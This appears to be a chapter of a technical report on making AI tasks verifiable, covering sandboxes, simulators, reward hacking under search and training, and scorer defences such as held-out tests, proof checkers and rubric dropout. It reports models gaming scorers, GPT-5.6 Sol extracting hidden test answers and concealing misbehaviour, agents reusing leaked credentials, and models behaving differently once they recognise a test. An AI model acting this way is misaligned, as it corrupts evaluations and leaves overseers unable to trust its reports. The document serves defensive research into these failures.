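AISI's sandbox was meant to separate the agents from the institute's other systems. It didn't protect people on the internet, because the evaluation left the internet connection open. The open connection also made resets incomplete, since restoring a virtual machine doesn't restore the internet. One agent left account credentials online, and agents in later runs found and used them. Those later runs had a different starting point from the earlier ones, so the 122 results aren't fully independent.

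### Choosing a substitute for the real world

A sandbox runs the real candidate and cuts it off from everything else. This isolation matters little if the task is to sort a list or repair a program that needs no outside service. But an agent that would normally look things up, download software or ask a colleague can't do so in a sandbox, and its score may understate what it could achieve outside. Anthropic wants a wider discussion of how to weigh the realism of internet access against its risks. One compromise is to put saved copies of the necessary pages and software inside each sandbox. The copies will go out of date, but they don't need a connection or a service that other sandboxes share.

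A simulator replaces the outside world with a program, so the score depends on how much the program's author knew. Engineers understand the physics of a power grid well enough to calculate what most changes will do, but the calculation leaves out a corroded switch that nobody has recorded, and a simulation of a patient leaves out far more.

Candidates can also behave differently if they recognise a simulator. Anthropic rebuilt the situation in which Claude Mythos 5 had caused one of its incidents and put two newer models in it. They took harmful actions substantially less often, but still at rates that worried the company. Whenever a model did so, it had first correctly stated that its environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the result to the real world. Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the newer models behaved better because of improved training or because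 they noticed they were in a test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Recognising the simulator matters most when the question is what a model would choose to do, because a model that knows it is in a simulator can still show that it can solve a problem.

Scoring a candidate on recorded data harms nobody new, because the events have already happened. A scorer can test a weather forecast against last year's temperatures repeatedly. Scoring is harder when the candidate's actions would have changed the events. Suppose a charity picked one of four letters at random for each donor and recorded the donations. A program can score the rule "send everyone letter B" by looking at the quarter of donors who got letter B. If the charity instead sent each donor ten letters in a row, each picked at random from four versions, there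 would be 4¹⁰, or about a million, possible sequences. Even with a million donors, only about one would have received any particular sequence, and the records wouldn't show how donors would have responded to a newly written letter.

A staged trial tests a candidate in the real world but starts small. Doctors give a new drug to a few volunteers at a low dose before giving it to hundreds, and a grid operator can try a change in one district before the rest. The early stages may miss harms that are rare or that appear only at full scale, such as a fault that spreads between districts. Staging also limits side effects without eliminating them, so it can make an evaluation acceptable, but it doesn't make the task easy to verify.

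### Checking that a scorer leaves nothing behind

You can test the independence condition by scoring candidate b from a clean start, scoring it again straight after another candidate, and comparing the results.

```python
def leaves_something(score, rebuild, a, b):
    rebuild()                   # make the whole environment afresh
    alone = score(b)
    rebuild()
    score(a)                    # the scorer does its own cleaning up
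    after_a = score(b)
    return alone != after_a     # True: scoring a changed b's score
```

The `rebuild` function has to create the environment from scratch and mustn't rely on the scorer's own clean-up, since that is what the test is checking. If the scorer is noisy, compare averages over many repetitions instead of single scores. The rest of the check takes an hour or two for a simple scorer:

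1. Run the function on several pairs, in both orders. Include a correct candidate, an empty one, and a deliberately messy one that writes extra files and leaves a process running. An empty candidate that passes after a correct one has found a leftover.
2. Score the same candidates all at once, and see whether any result differs from when they ran alone.
3. List the files, running processes and database records before and after scoring. Account for every difference.
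4. From inside the sandbox, try to reach an outside address and a neighbouring sandbox. Both attempts must fail, whatever the configuration file says.
5. During the real run, slip in an empty candidate every few hundred attempts and keep a log of attempted connections. Stop if the empty candidate passes or if any connection succeeds.

The last step is necessary because the author's messy candidate is only a guess at what a model will do after a million attempts. A task that can't work without an open connection will fail step 4. It may still be worth using in a supervised evaluation, but it doesn't meet the definition, even if its scorer is short and accurate.

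## What happens when a model is trained against the scorer

A scorer's error rates are measured on a particular set of attempts, and training changes the attempts a model makes. Attempts that score well become more common, including wrong ones that scored well by mistake. So a scorer that catches nearly all the mistakes in ordinary attempts can miss nearly all the mistakes that a trained model still makes. This is how reward hacking arises. It requires scoring errors that the model can learn to trigger, whereas random errors mostly slow training down.

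### Choosing the best of many attempts

The problem appears even without training, when someone makes many attempts and keeps the one with the best score. If the Golomb scorer lacked its first check, the three marks 0, 1, 3 would beat every valid four-mark ruler. If one attempt in 1,000 were this three-mark ruler, someone who tested the scorer on 100 ordinary attempts would have a 90% chance of never seeing the fault, while someone who generated 1,000 rulers and kept the shortest would probably end up with three marks.

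In general, let q be the share of attempts that contain an error with a higher score than any honest attempt can get. The chance that the best of N attempts is one of these errors is

$$1-(1-q)^N$$

| Attempts (N) | Chance of choosing an error, if q = 0.1% |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | over 99.99% |

The formula applies to graded scores. If the scorer only returns pass or fail, and someone picks at random among the passes, the chance that the pick is wrong doesn't depend on N. More attempts only make it more likely that something passes. That is still dangerous on a task with no solution, because every pass is then false and a long enough search will find one.

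### A scorer that never runs the program

*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (Reddy and Karmakar, 2026) measured this effect with very small programs. The programs used six operations on whole numbers: add 1, subtract 1, double, triple, negate and square. Each of the 60 tasks had a hidden program four operations long. A candidate program's true quality was the share of eight test inputs on which its output matched the hidden program's.

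They compared two ways of choosing among N random candidates. One ran the candidates and measured their true quality. The other was a simple statistical formula fitted to 1,000 random programs with known quality. It looked only at a program's length and at how often each operation, and each pair of neighbouring operations, occurred. To compare the two, the researchers defined soundness as

$$\mathrm{Snd@}N=\frac{\text{average true quality of the scorer's choice}}{\text{average true quality of the best candidate}}$$

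| Candidates (N) | 1 | 16 | 128 | 512 | 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soundness of the learned scorer | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.13 |

Running the programs has a soundness of 1.00 at every N because the researchers defined quality by the results of running them. A program could match all eight outputs and still differ from the hidden one on other inputs. The learned scorer also has a soundness of 1.00 at N = 1, but only because there is just one candidate to choose.

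Much of the fall comes from the denominator. With 2,048 candidates, the best one matched 83% of the outputs on average, against 8% for a random program. The learned scorer's choices improved until there were about 512 candidates and then got worse, ending at 10%, only slightly better than picking at random. Meanwhile, its estimates of how good its choices were kept rising.

The experiment is small enough to run on a laptop, and Reddy and Karmakar present it as a test of a mechanism. They also wrote down what would count as failure and then ran a larger version, with ten operations and about 10 billion possible programs. In that version, the quality of a weak scorer's choices levelled off instead of falling. A stronger scorer's choices were still improving at N = 4,096, although its soundness had dropped from 0.94 to 0.59. So a long search doesn't always make a learned scorer's choices worse,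 but in these experiments each extra candidate brought less and less benefit.

Language models that judge code without running it showed a milder version of this effect. The judges read Python programs written by Claude Haiku 4.5, and the researchers ran the real tests to see which worked. With Haiku 4.5 also as the judge, soundness on 60 problems fell from 0.84 at N = 2 to 0.73 at N = 32. With the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, it fell from 0.86 to 0.82, which could be chance. The researchers did not ask for deceptive programs in this test. When they did ask a model for subtly wrong code, most of its programs were correct, and the programs that fooled the judge most badly came from ordinary attempts.

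### From choosing to training

Training repeats this selection thousands of times, and each round starts from a model that the previous round has changed:

1. The model makes many attempts, and a few wrong ones pass.
2. The training algorithm can't tell these from correct attempts, so it makes both more likely.
3. In the next round, more of the wrong attempts are of the kind that passes.
4. The false-pass rate rises, although nobody has changed the scorer.

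As a simplified example, suppose 20% of attempts are correct, 1% contain a fault that the scorer misses, and 79% contain a fault that it catches. Training then increases the frequency of the correct attempts and of those with missed faults by the same factor, relative to the attempts that fail.

| Factor | Correct | Wrong but accepted | Wrong and rejected | False-pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
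| 1 | 20% | 1% | 79% | 1.25% |
| 10 | 69% | 3.5% | 27% | 11% |
| 100 | 92% | 4.6% | 3.6% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 95% | 4.7% | 0.4% | 93% |

This training run raises accuracy from 20% to 95%, a success by most standards, but the share of wrong attempts that the scorer catches falls from 79 in 80 to about one in 14. The outcome is much worse on a hard task. If only 0.1% of attempts are correct at the start and 1% contain the fault, faulty attempts stay ten times as common as correct ones, and the model ends up wrong about 91% of the time with a nearly perfect score.

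In a real model the ratio of faulty to correct attempts can change, because one set of weights produces the answers to every question. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when it gets worse. Let P be the share of attempts that pass and h the share of those passes that are false, so that P(1 − h) of all attempts are correct. Training pushes P up. Correctness nevertheless falls whenever

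$$P\,\frac{dh}{dt} > (1-h)\,\frac{dP}{dt}$$

For example, if P rises from 60% to 80% while h rises from 10% to 40%, the score improves but the share of correct attempts falls from 54% to 48%.

Moya and colleagues identify two effects that can raise h. First, false passes contribute to each update in proportion to how common they are, so they can reinforce themselves. Second, a change that favours correct attempts over rejected ones may also favour false passes over correct attempts. For example, a model that learns to pay close attention to the example tests in a programming task may write better programs, but it may also learn to write programs that handle only those examples. This second effect can also lower h.

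Scorers with the same false-pass rate before training can lead to different amounts of hacking. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes a controlled experiment with 64 questions. The scorer accepted exactly one wrong answer to each, which kept the false-pass rate fixed while the researchers varied how many questions shared the same wrong answer. More sharing led to more hacking at every learning rate for which training converged. When each question had its own copy of the model, the effect disappeared. A fault in a program that scores thousands of tasks is therefore more dangerous than thousands of unrelated faults in separate scorers, even if an audit finds the same error rate for both.

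A model exploits a fault in its scorer only if it finds the fault and gains enough reward from it. *Checking the Checkers* summarises experiments in which Egashira and colleagues planted faults in the scorers of simple arithmetic tasks. When the scorer passed any answer containing the word "python", the model's real accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% after training with a correct scorer. When the scorer rewarded answers that opened with "Certainly", accuracy was 64.3%. The model didn't exploit a fault that worked only half the time, because the fault brought too little extra reward.

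Faults that nobody planted can be just as damaging. *Checking the Checkers* describes a run, judged by a language model, in which 94% of the outputs shrank to a stock opening phrase with no solution. With another judge, five of ten training runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly into empty answers. In a study of incomplete unit tests, the training reward was inflated by 8.37 points while accuracy on separate tests hardly changed. Outcomes also differ a lot between runs. When Khalifa and colleagues let a model overwrite the program that ran its tests, it learned to do so in only two of eight runs that used reinforcement learning alone.

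Most researchers have to infer hacking from separate tests because they don't know the true score of each attempt. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) avoids this problem by using tasks for which a program can compute the exact reward. The experiments damaged the scorer one stage at a time. In every repeated run, training with a scorer that accepted too much led to lower true reward than training on the exact reward, and the difference was statistically significant in most of them.

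Reddy and Karmakar trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to write short Python programs, using a learned scorer that looked at surface features of the code as the reward. They also scored the programs by running tests. Over 400 steps, the learned score rose from 0.44 to 0.62. The test score first rose to 0.62, then fell to 0.06, by which time the model was writing useless fragments of about 17 tokens. This was a single run, and a comparison run that used real tests as its reward also finished well below its peak, at 0.46 after reaching 0.69, so the scorer may not account for the whole fall.

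### Faults in mathematical search

Google's AlphaEvolve doesn't retrain its language model during a search, but it selects for high scores just as strongly as training does. The model writes programs, a scorer runs them, and the system prompts the model to vary the ones that scored best. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao et al., 2025) describes using AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. It rediscovered the best known solution in most cases and found a better one in several.

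AlphaEvolve also found faults in the team's scorers, which the team calls a "cheating phenomenon". Some scorers checked a condition at a limited number of points when it had to hold everywhere. Suppose a function must never fall below zero, and the scorer checks it only at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The function cos(20πx) would pass because it equals 1 at each of those points, even though it falls to −1 halfway between them. Hardly anyone would submit this function by accident, but each program that AlphaEvolve writes may search through millions of constructions, so it is likely to find an error that turns up once in a million candidates. Other faults came from relying on answers from cheap language models.

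A graded score can guide a search towards such errors as well as towards good solutions. A pass/fail scorer would reduce the errors' advantage, but it would also make the search harder. For a problem about arranging cylinders so that they all touch one another, the obvious score is the number that touch. Georgiev and colleagues had more success with a score based on the distances between the cylinders, because it rewarded arrangements that came close.

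### Three readings for GPT-5.6 Sol

Reward hacking can make an evaluation almost impossible to interpret. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 to estimate its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same agent program. METR counts exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids as cheating. In some attempts the model tried to get information about hidden tests, and in another task it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer.

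| How METR treats a cheating attempt | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| As if it had never happened | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest reading is at least 24 times the lowest, even though both come from the same model and the same attempts. 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. The long tasks have a large influence on the result, but only five of the 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*.

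None of the three rules recovers what the model could have done honestly. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure assumes that the model couldn't have solved the task properly, which may be false. Counting it as a success gives credit for work that the model didn't do. Leaving it out removes all the data on several of the most informative long tasks. METR doesn't regard any of the figures as robust. It concluded from other benchmark results and the long-term trend that the model was not far beyond its competitors. (OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, though METR says that the review didn't change its conclusions.)

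METR was measuring the model, not training it, so the model already had the tendency to exploit the scorer. METR says that how often this happened may also depend on the prompts and the wording of the tasks. Either way, a scorer that was safe for measuring earlier models may not be safe for this one.

### Does the habit spread?

A model that learns to exploit scorers may also start to behave badly in other ways. Researchers call it "emergent misalignment" when training in one narrow kind of bad behaviour leads to others. Anthropic's 2025 study *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* reports that reward hacking can have this effect in the kind of reinforcement learning the company uses for its products. *School of Reward Hacks* reports a similar spread when the hacked tasks are harmless.

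If so, the harm from a leaky scorer extends beyond the task it scores. For example, a false pass on a trivial programming exercise could affect how the model behaves when someone gives it access to their files.

Attempts to fix the wider behaviour may only hide it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) finds that after common remedies, a model can seem improved but still misbehave when particular triggers appear. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) finds that safety training can increase or reduce harmful behaviour, depending on how researchers design the environment. A developer who discovers a leaky scorer late can't assume that safety training has undone its effects, and should at least test the model in settings that resemble the leaky task.

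### Is "hacking" the right word?

There is a good argument that a model that "hacks" its scorer hasn't broken the rules, although the word suggests it has. A student hasn't cheated, for example, if a misprint in the answer key gives them full marks for a wrong answer. The scorer is the only statement of the goal that enters the training algorithm. If an attempt passes, training makes similar attempts more likely, whatever the scorer's author had in mind. On this view, the model did what it was trained to do, and blaming it distracts from the author's mistake in specifying the reward.

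This description fits some cases very well. The six-operation experiment, for example, used a statistical formula to choose among programs that were generated at random, without regard to how they would score.

It fits GPT-5.6 Sol less well. METR's definition of cheating includes strategies that the task forbids, so in those cases the model had been told what its user didn't want. METR also saw the model reason about being in an evaluation, and OpenAI reported incidents in which the model concealed misbehaviour or tried to get another copy of itself to hide the evidence. People who hide what they have done usually know that others would object, but the inference is weaker for a model because training could have rewarded concealment too.

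The two accounts are compatible. One explains where the behaviour came from, and the other describes what the model can represent about its user's wishes by the time it acts. Fixing the scorer would be enough only if the reward fully explained the behaviour. But one of the papers that *Conditional misalignment* cites finds that inoculation prompting, which means instructing a model to misbehave during training, improves its behaviour afterwards. The model seems to learn different lessons from the same act depending on whether it had permission. A task author should therefore fix the scorer and also say plainly in the task description what isn't allowed.

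### Defending a scorer

Better records of a training run won't reveal false passes on their own. Moya and colleagues prove this by comparing two situations in which the scorer accepts the same answers, but in one all of those answers are correct and in the other some are wrong. The scores are identical, so training proceeds identically and leaves the same records, and no program that relies only on those records can tell the two situations apart. A rule that keeps the model close to its starting point also can't guarantee fewer false passes without losing correct answers. The proof assumes that the scorer never rejects a correct answer and that nobody uses outside knowledge of what a correct answer looks like, so a defence has to supply that knowledge.

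The simplest check is a held-out scorer, one that plays no part in training. Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention*, its guidance for AlphaEvolve users, recommends testing the winning programs on new data after the search and keeping the scoring code where the language model can't see it. In the study of incomplete unit tests, separate tests showed that the extra reward didn't reflect real improvement. The second scorer has to differ from the one used in training, because a copy with the same omission will accept the same errors. It also becomes less reliable if developers keep choosing whichever model does best on it, since they are then optimizing against that scorer too, though more slowly.

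The top-scoring attempts are also worth reading, because selection concentrates errors there. If one attempt in 1,000 has an inflated score, reading 50 at random finds it 5% of the time, while reading only the top scorer finds it whenever the inflated score is higher than every accurate one. Reddy and Karmakar tested a version of this idea by correcting their learned scorer with true results. In the small language, 150 corrections on programs that the scorer had selected helped more than 1,500 on random programs. But on real Python code, 720 corrections on selected programs helped slightly less than 720 on random ones.

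They also tried corrections during training. Every 25 steps, they refitted the scorer using real test results for about 10% of the recent attempts. The model's final score on the real tests was 0.40 with these corrections and 0.06 without them. When a language model supplied the corrections instead, the score was 0.29. The size of the corrections was almost unrelated to the amount of hacking, though the team had hoped to use it as a warning sign. METR worries that if models are trained on what monitors find, a large drop in visible misbehaviour in later models may only mean that they have learned to hide it. It therefore welcomes OpenAI's practice of not training against the model's written reasoning.

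**Exact arithmetic.** Google Cloud lists rounding errors among the faults that AlphaEvolve may exploit. Computers store most decimals only approximately, so Python calculates 0.2 − 0.1 as 0.1 but 0.3 − 0.2 as 0.09999999999999998. If the Golomb scorer allowed decimals, the evenly spaced marks 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 would pass because the three computed distances would all differ. The scorer prevents this by requiring whole numbers, which Python handles exactly, though fractions would also work. For functions whose input can be any value in a range, interval arithmetic tracks the largest possible rounding error and can check a whole stretch of the function at once, which would also catch the cosine that dips between the grid points. These methods are slower, so a search can use ordinary decimals and apply them only to its best results.

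Penalties need similar care. Google Cloud warns that AlphaEvolve may ignore a requirement if the penalty for breaking it is smaller than the benefit. Suppose the Golomb scorer added half a unit to the length for each repeated distance. The marks 0, 1, 2, 3 have three repeats, so they would score 3 + 1.5 = 4.5, beating the best valid four-mark ruler, which scores 6. The actual scorer returns no score for a ruler that breaks the rules.

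*Humanize Olympiad Agents* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses a different check for each way a formal proof can go wrong. The system writes its proofs in Lean, a formal language for mathematics. A program called Comparator builds each proof in a sandbox and confirms that it proves the original statement, since a solver could otherwise prove an easier one. Comparator then restricts which axioms the proof may use, because a proof could otherwise assume what it should establish, and passes the result to Lean's own proof checker. A separate language model also compares the work with the original problem, without seeing the solver's reasoning. The system solved 251 of 304 research-level problems, while GPT-5.6 without it solved 112. Strict checking is therefore compatible with good results, but the figures don't show how many false passes each check prevented.

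Using more than one scorer helps most when the scorers fail for different reasons. If two scorers each accept 2% of wrong attempts and their errors are unrelated, both will accept only 0.04%. If they accept the same wrong attempts, the second adds nothing. Language models seem to share many errors. *Checking the Checkers* reports that nine leading models used as judges provided only about as much information as two independent votes. A proof checker and a human reader make a better pair than two similar language models.

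### A short scorer can leave something out

The definition of an easy-to-verify task requires a short scorer partly so that people can read it and find faults before a model does. But a scorer can also be short because its author forgot a requirement, and each missing requirement lets a model pass with an answer that should fail. For example, removing the first check from the Golomb scorer makes it shorter but incorrect.

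Helff and colleagues found a case that was harder to spot. Their tasks, as Moya and colleagues describe them, gave a model labelled examples and asked for a general rule that explained the labels. The scorer checked whether the answer gave the right label for each example. Models trained against it often skipped the rule and listed the labels one by one. *Checking the Checkers* reports that one model did this on up to 74% of the hard tasks. Every label the scorer accepted was correct, but it never tested whether the answer was a rule. Testing answers on examples the model hadn't seen would have taken a few more lines of code and rejected the lists.

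For each requirement in the task description, a task author should find the line of the scorer that enforces it. If no line does, the author has to add one or drop the requirement. Sometimes nobody can write the line, as with a rule that code must be easy for other people to maintain. A scorer without that line can still be short, accurate about everything it checks, and useful for measuring a model that has never trained against it. But training against it can teach the model to neglect the requirement, because the scorer doesn't penalize the neglect.

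## Making a hard-to-verify task easier to verify

If nobody can write code that enforces a requirement, the task's author may still be able to change the task so that a program can score it. Which change will work depends on why the task is hard to verify.

| What goes wrong | Example | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| People don't agree on what a good solution is | Choosing a city's new logo | A written list of criteria, or a measurable stand-in |
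| People agree, but nobody can write the rule as a program | Saying whether a photograph shows a bus | Stored answers, or a model trained on people's verdicts |
| Each score costs too much | Improving a very large model's training recipe | A smaller version of the task |
| The truth arrives late | Writing a business strategy | Old cases with known outcomes, or an early stand-in |
| Trying a candidate does harm | Finding the best dose of a drug | A simulator, or recorded data |

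Tasks that have a scoring rule but are expensive to score will probably be automated sooner than tasks that have no scoring rule. Developers can make progress on the first kind by spending more money, buying faster hardware or learning more from each attempt, but none of these creates a scoring rule for the second kind.

For tasks without a rule, we also need to know how well people judge the results. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) call a task "fuzzy" if it has no clear criteria for success. People judge some fuzzy tasks very well. Almost anyone can tell whether a photograph shows a bus, though few could write down how they do it. Bowkis and colleagues call fuzzy tasks "hard to supervise" if human judgement of them is systematically wrong. In the 19th century, for example, physicists widely believed in the aether, a medium that was supposed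 to carry light.

If people judge well, a developer can collect their verdicts and train a model to score answers the same way. But the model will also learn any mistakes they make, so if they judge badly, a high rate of agreement with experts doesn't show that its scores are right.

### Waiting for the truth

Some tasks become easier to check with time. A strategy memo is hard to judge on the day it is written, but six months later some of its predictions have come true and others haven't. For other tasks, waiting doesn't help. Experts can disagree about whether a research programme is promising, or whether a definition captures the intended idea, and still disagree two years later because nothing has happened that would settle the question.

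The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in an essay on automating AI safety research, argues that training on long-delayed results takes a lot of time and that there are few such results to learn from. For example, a company that hires a bad head of marketing will eventually notice that it has no new customers, but if each training step had to wait six months for its scores, 1,000 steps would take 500 years.

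One way to make a task easier to verify is to use old cases. A model can write a memo about a decision that a company faced in 2023, and a program can compare the memo's predictions with what happened next. This removes the wait for the outcome, but the model's training data has to end before the outcome became known. Otherwise, the model may repeat the outcome from that data instead of predicting it. We also can't tell from an old case whether the model's advice was good if the company did something else.

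Another option is to score an earlier outcome, such as whether the company is still following the advice after six weeks. This favours advice that people like at first over advice that takes longer to show benefits.

### Preparing answers and tests in advance

Wei describes answer keys as a way of doing the work beforehand, so that each later check takes almost no effort. A key gives a fuzzy task a clear rule for judging answers and makes a slow check fast. But a key may not cover every correct answer. For Wei's example "Name a Dutch soccer player", a list of famous players is enough to check many answers, but somebody still has to look up a second-division goalkeeper who isn't on it, or the scorer will reject a correct answer.

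The key also checks only the answer, not the rest of the solution. A pupil who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes gets 1/4, which is correct, but the same trick wrongly turns 12/24 into 1/4. Yuan, Mang and colleagues (2025), in *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, report that language models also reach right answers by unsound steps. This doesn't matter if the task was only to find the number, but every such answer is a false pass if the task was to show why the number is right. Yuan and colleagues' remedy is to score the reasoning against written criteria, which again requires something to judge the reasoning.

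A test suite does for programs what a key does for questions, but it changes the task from "works on every input" to "works on these inputs". Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, found an instructive case in Terminal-Bench. The task is to write a fast program that takes a square table of numbers A, a matrix, and finds a number λ and a list of numbers v such that

$$Av=\lambda v$$

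where λ has to be the largest such number in size. The equation is easy to check for any given matrix. But the official correctness tests used only one random matrix of each size from 2×2 to 10×10, because both tests reset the random number generator to the same starting point. The speed test used 100 more matrices of each size and discarded the answers without checking them.

One agent wrote a special shortcut for 2×2 matrices and got full marks. Sun and colleagues' system then tried 4,083 matrices and found one that breaks it:

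$$A=\begin{pmatrix}-5.4\times10^{23} & -5.4\times10^{23}\\ -0.53 & 0.93\end{pmatrix}$$

The shortcut subtracts the top-left entry from λ. The true difference is less than 1, but neighboring numbers the computer can store at this size are about 67 million apart, so the computed difference is zero. The program then returns v = (−1, 0). The second entry of Av is 0.53 and the second entry of λv is 0, so the equation Av = λv fails.

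More random matrices of the same kind wouldn't have exposed the fault, because the agent had tried 500 of each size without a failure. The test author needed matrices whose entries differ enormously in magnitude. Sun and colleagues call the agent's solution reward hacking. The fault may equally be an ordinary rounding error, though the agent kept the shortcut even after one of its later tests reported a failure on a 2×2 matrix.

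### Formal statements and proof checkers

A proof checker covers every case at once, which no set of tests can do. Comparator, which Zhang and colleagues used in their Olympiad system, doesn't need a proof in advance, so it also works on questions nobody has answered.

Someone still has to check that the formal statement matches the original question, but only once per task, and before any solver starts looking for ways to exploit a mismatch. A mistake in this check affects every candidate. For instance, if the statement's assumptions contradict one another, any conclusion follows from them, and the checker will accept a valid proof that doesn't answer the original question.

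Zhang and colleagues extended the method to physics problems, which come in words and diagrams:

1. A model separates the physical laws, the given values, the results of earlier parts and the claim to prove.
2. Another model writes these as a Lean statement, using existing libraries of formal mathematics and physics where it can.
3. A reviewer compares the statement with the original problem. It rejects a statement that leaves out a law or a value from the diagram, that is true by definition, or that assumes the answer.
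4. Once the statement passes, nobody may change it, and the solver can only supply the proof.

The reviewer is itself a language model, so the whole procedure is less certain than the proof check at the end. Even in this project, a language model rather than Lean graded the answers to the 2026 physics and chemistry Olympiads. It used the official marking schemes, and people checked its grades.

A formal statement leaves out any part of the question that can't be expressed formally. For example, a proof can show that a bridge design stays within a given stress limit under given loads, but an engineer has to judge whether the bridge will face those loads in use.

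### Rubrics and model judges

A rubric is a written list of criteria, each with a weight, and it is the usual repair when a good answer has many qualities and no single correct form. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, proposed using rubric scores to extend reinforcement learning beyond tasks with one clear answer. They wanted something less opaque than a network trained on people's preferences. A judge, normally a language model, decides whether a response meets each criterion, and the score is

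$$R=\frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion k, and $s_k$ is 1 if the response meets it and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose someone asks what to do about their father's chest pain. The rubric gives 6 points for telling them to call an ambulance, 2 for saying that he shouldn't drive himself, and 2 for clear language. A response that clearly tells them to call an ambulance but doesn't say that he shouldn't drive himself scores 8/10.

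The rubric restores an agreed standard, or at least one that people can read and argue about, but it doesn't cover anything that isn't on its list. The judge supplies the missing program, but its weights count towards the scorer's length. A rubric therefore makes a task easier to verify, but the task still doesn't meet the definition of easy-to-verify because the scorer isn't short.

The best affordable judge on PaperBench agreed fairly well with human graders, but it was grading attempts by models that hadn't been trained on its grades. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026; Minglai Yang, not the Yang cited earlier) studied what happens when models are trained on a judge's grades. They trained models on medical and science questions with a cheap judge, GPT-4o-mini. Every 20 training steps, they gave the model a separate set of questions and had both the cheap judge and a stronger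 one, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade the answers. The stronger judge cost about 20 times as much, too much to use on every training attempt.

Both judges' scores rose for about the first 240 steps of medical training. Then the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% and began to fall, while the weaker judge's kept rising to 72%. The gap between them widened from 29 points to 44. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak within 600 steps. By then, the answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, and all reached the maximum length.

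Generic criteria probably made this easier. Many rubrics included items such as "well-organized", and a model that opens every answer with a bulleted summary can satisfy that item whatever the rest of the answer contains. Nearly all of the weaker judge's mistakes also favoured the model, and it rarely rejected a criterion that the stronger judge accepted.

The stronger judge is also a language model, and although doctors wrote the rubrics for the medical test, no doctor graded these answers. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the judge's scores could rise and then fall because its errors change as the answers change. A judge that was always too harsh by the same amount couldn't produce that pattern. The collapse into templates makes it more likely that the answers really did get worse.

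### Hiding part of the rubric

Yang and colleagues address this by leaving out a random part of the rubric at each training step. They score all 16 attempts at a question on the same remaining criteria, so the scores stay comparable, and they use a different selection the next time the question comes up.

To see why this might help, compare two responses with one that meets no criteria. The first response meets a single criterion worth 4 points. The second meets four criteria worth 1 point each. With the full rubric, both lead by 4 points. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being left out, both lead by 2 points on average, but the first gets nothing half the time, while the second gets nothing only one time in 16. A trick that satisfies one criterion therefore earns a much less steady reward than an answer that is better in several ways. (Yang and colleagues offer this kind of argument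 as an intuition, and say that they haven't established the mechanism.)

These are the stronger judge's scores for their largest model, which has 8 billion parameters:

| Share of criteria left out | Medicine: best score | Medicine: average over steps 400–600 | Science: best score | Science: average over steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
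| About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Hiding criteria slowed the decline but didn't stop it. With half of them hidden, the science score still fell by 16.4 points from its peak. The best scores with and without hidden criteria hardly differ in medicine and differ by about 2 points in science, so a developer who can consult a stronger judge every 20 steps could get most of the benefit by stopping at the peak. Hiding criteria is more useful to a developer who can't. Hiding 60% of the medical criteria gave a slightly worse result than hiding none, presumably because the remaining criteria no longer covered the whole task.

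Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method, because when one is hidden, a copy may remain. If three criteria test the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being hidden, all three are hidden only 12.5% of the time. Grouping similar criteria and hiding each group as a unit raises that to 50%, and it improved the results at every model size.

None of this can add a criterion that the author forgot. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) separates two reasons why a rubric score can mislead. The first is that the judge may give credit for a criterion that better judges say the response doesn't meet, which using a better judge solves. The second is that the rubric itself may be at fault, so that even strong judges who follow it prefer a response that judges without a rubric consider worse overall.

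Better criteria may make a task easier to verify. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing the Tail*, locate the difficulty at the top of the scale, where a scorer can't tell an excellent response from a very good one. Most rubric items separate bad answers from acceptable ones, so they help little once every answer is acceptable. The researchers therefore focus on criteria that distinguish between the best responses.

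### Asking the judge for evidence

When a model judge returns only a number, nobody can check how it reached that number, and the number may not mean much. Sun and colleagues had a judge score 180 recorded attempts at Terminal-Bench tasks on a scale from 0 to 1. It gave 139 of them scores between 0.45 and 0.55, so the winner was often chosen by a difference of a few hundredths.

Their alternative uses several copies of a language model with separate jobs:

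1. One copy reads the task and a description of the starting state, but not the attempt, and lists the conditions that a solution must meet.
2. A critic looks for a bad result that would meet all the conditions, and for a good result that would break one.
3. Other copies propose a check for each condition, run it on the files that the agent left behind, and review whether the check was adequate.
4. An ordinary program combines the results by fixed rules. A check that crashed or couldn't run never counts as a pass.

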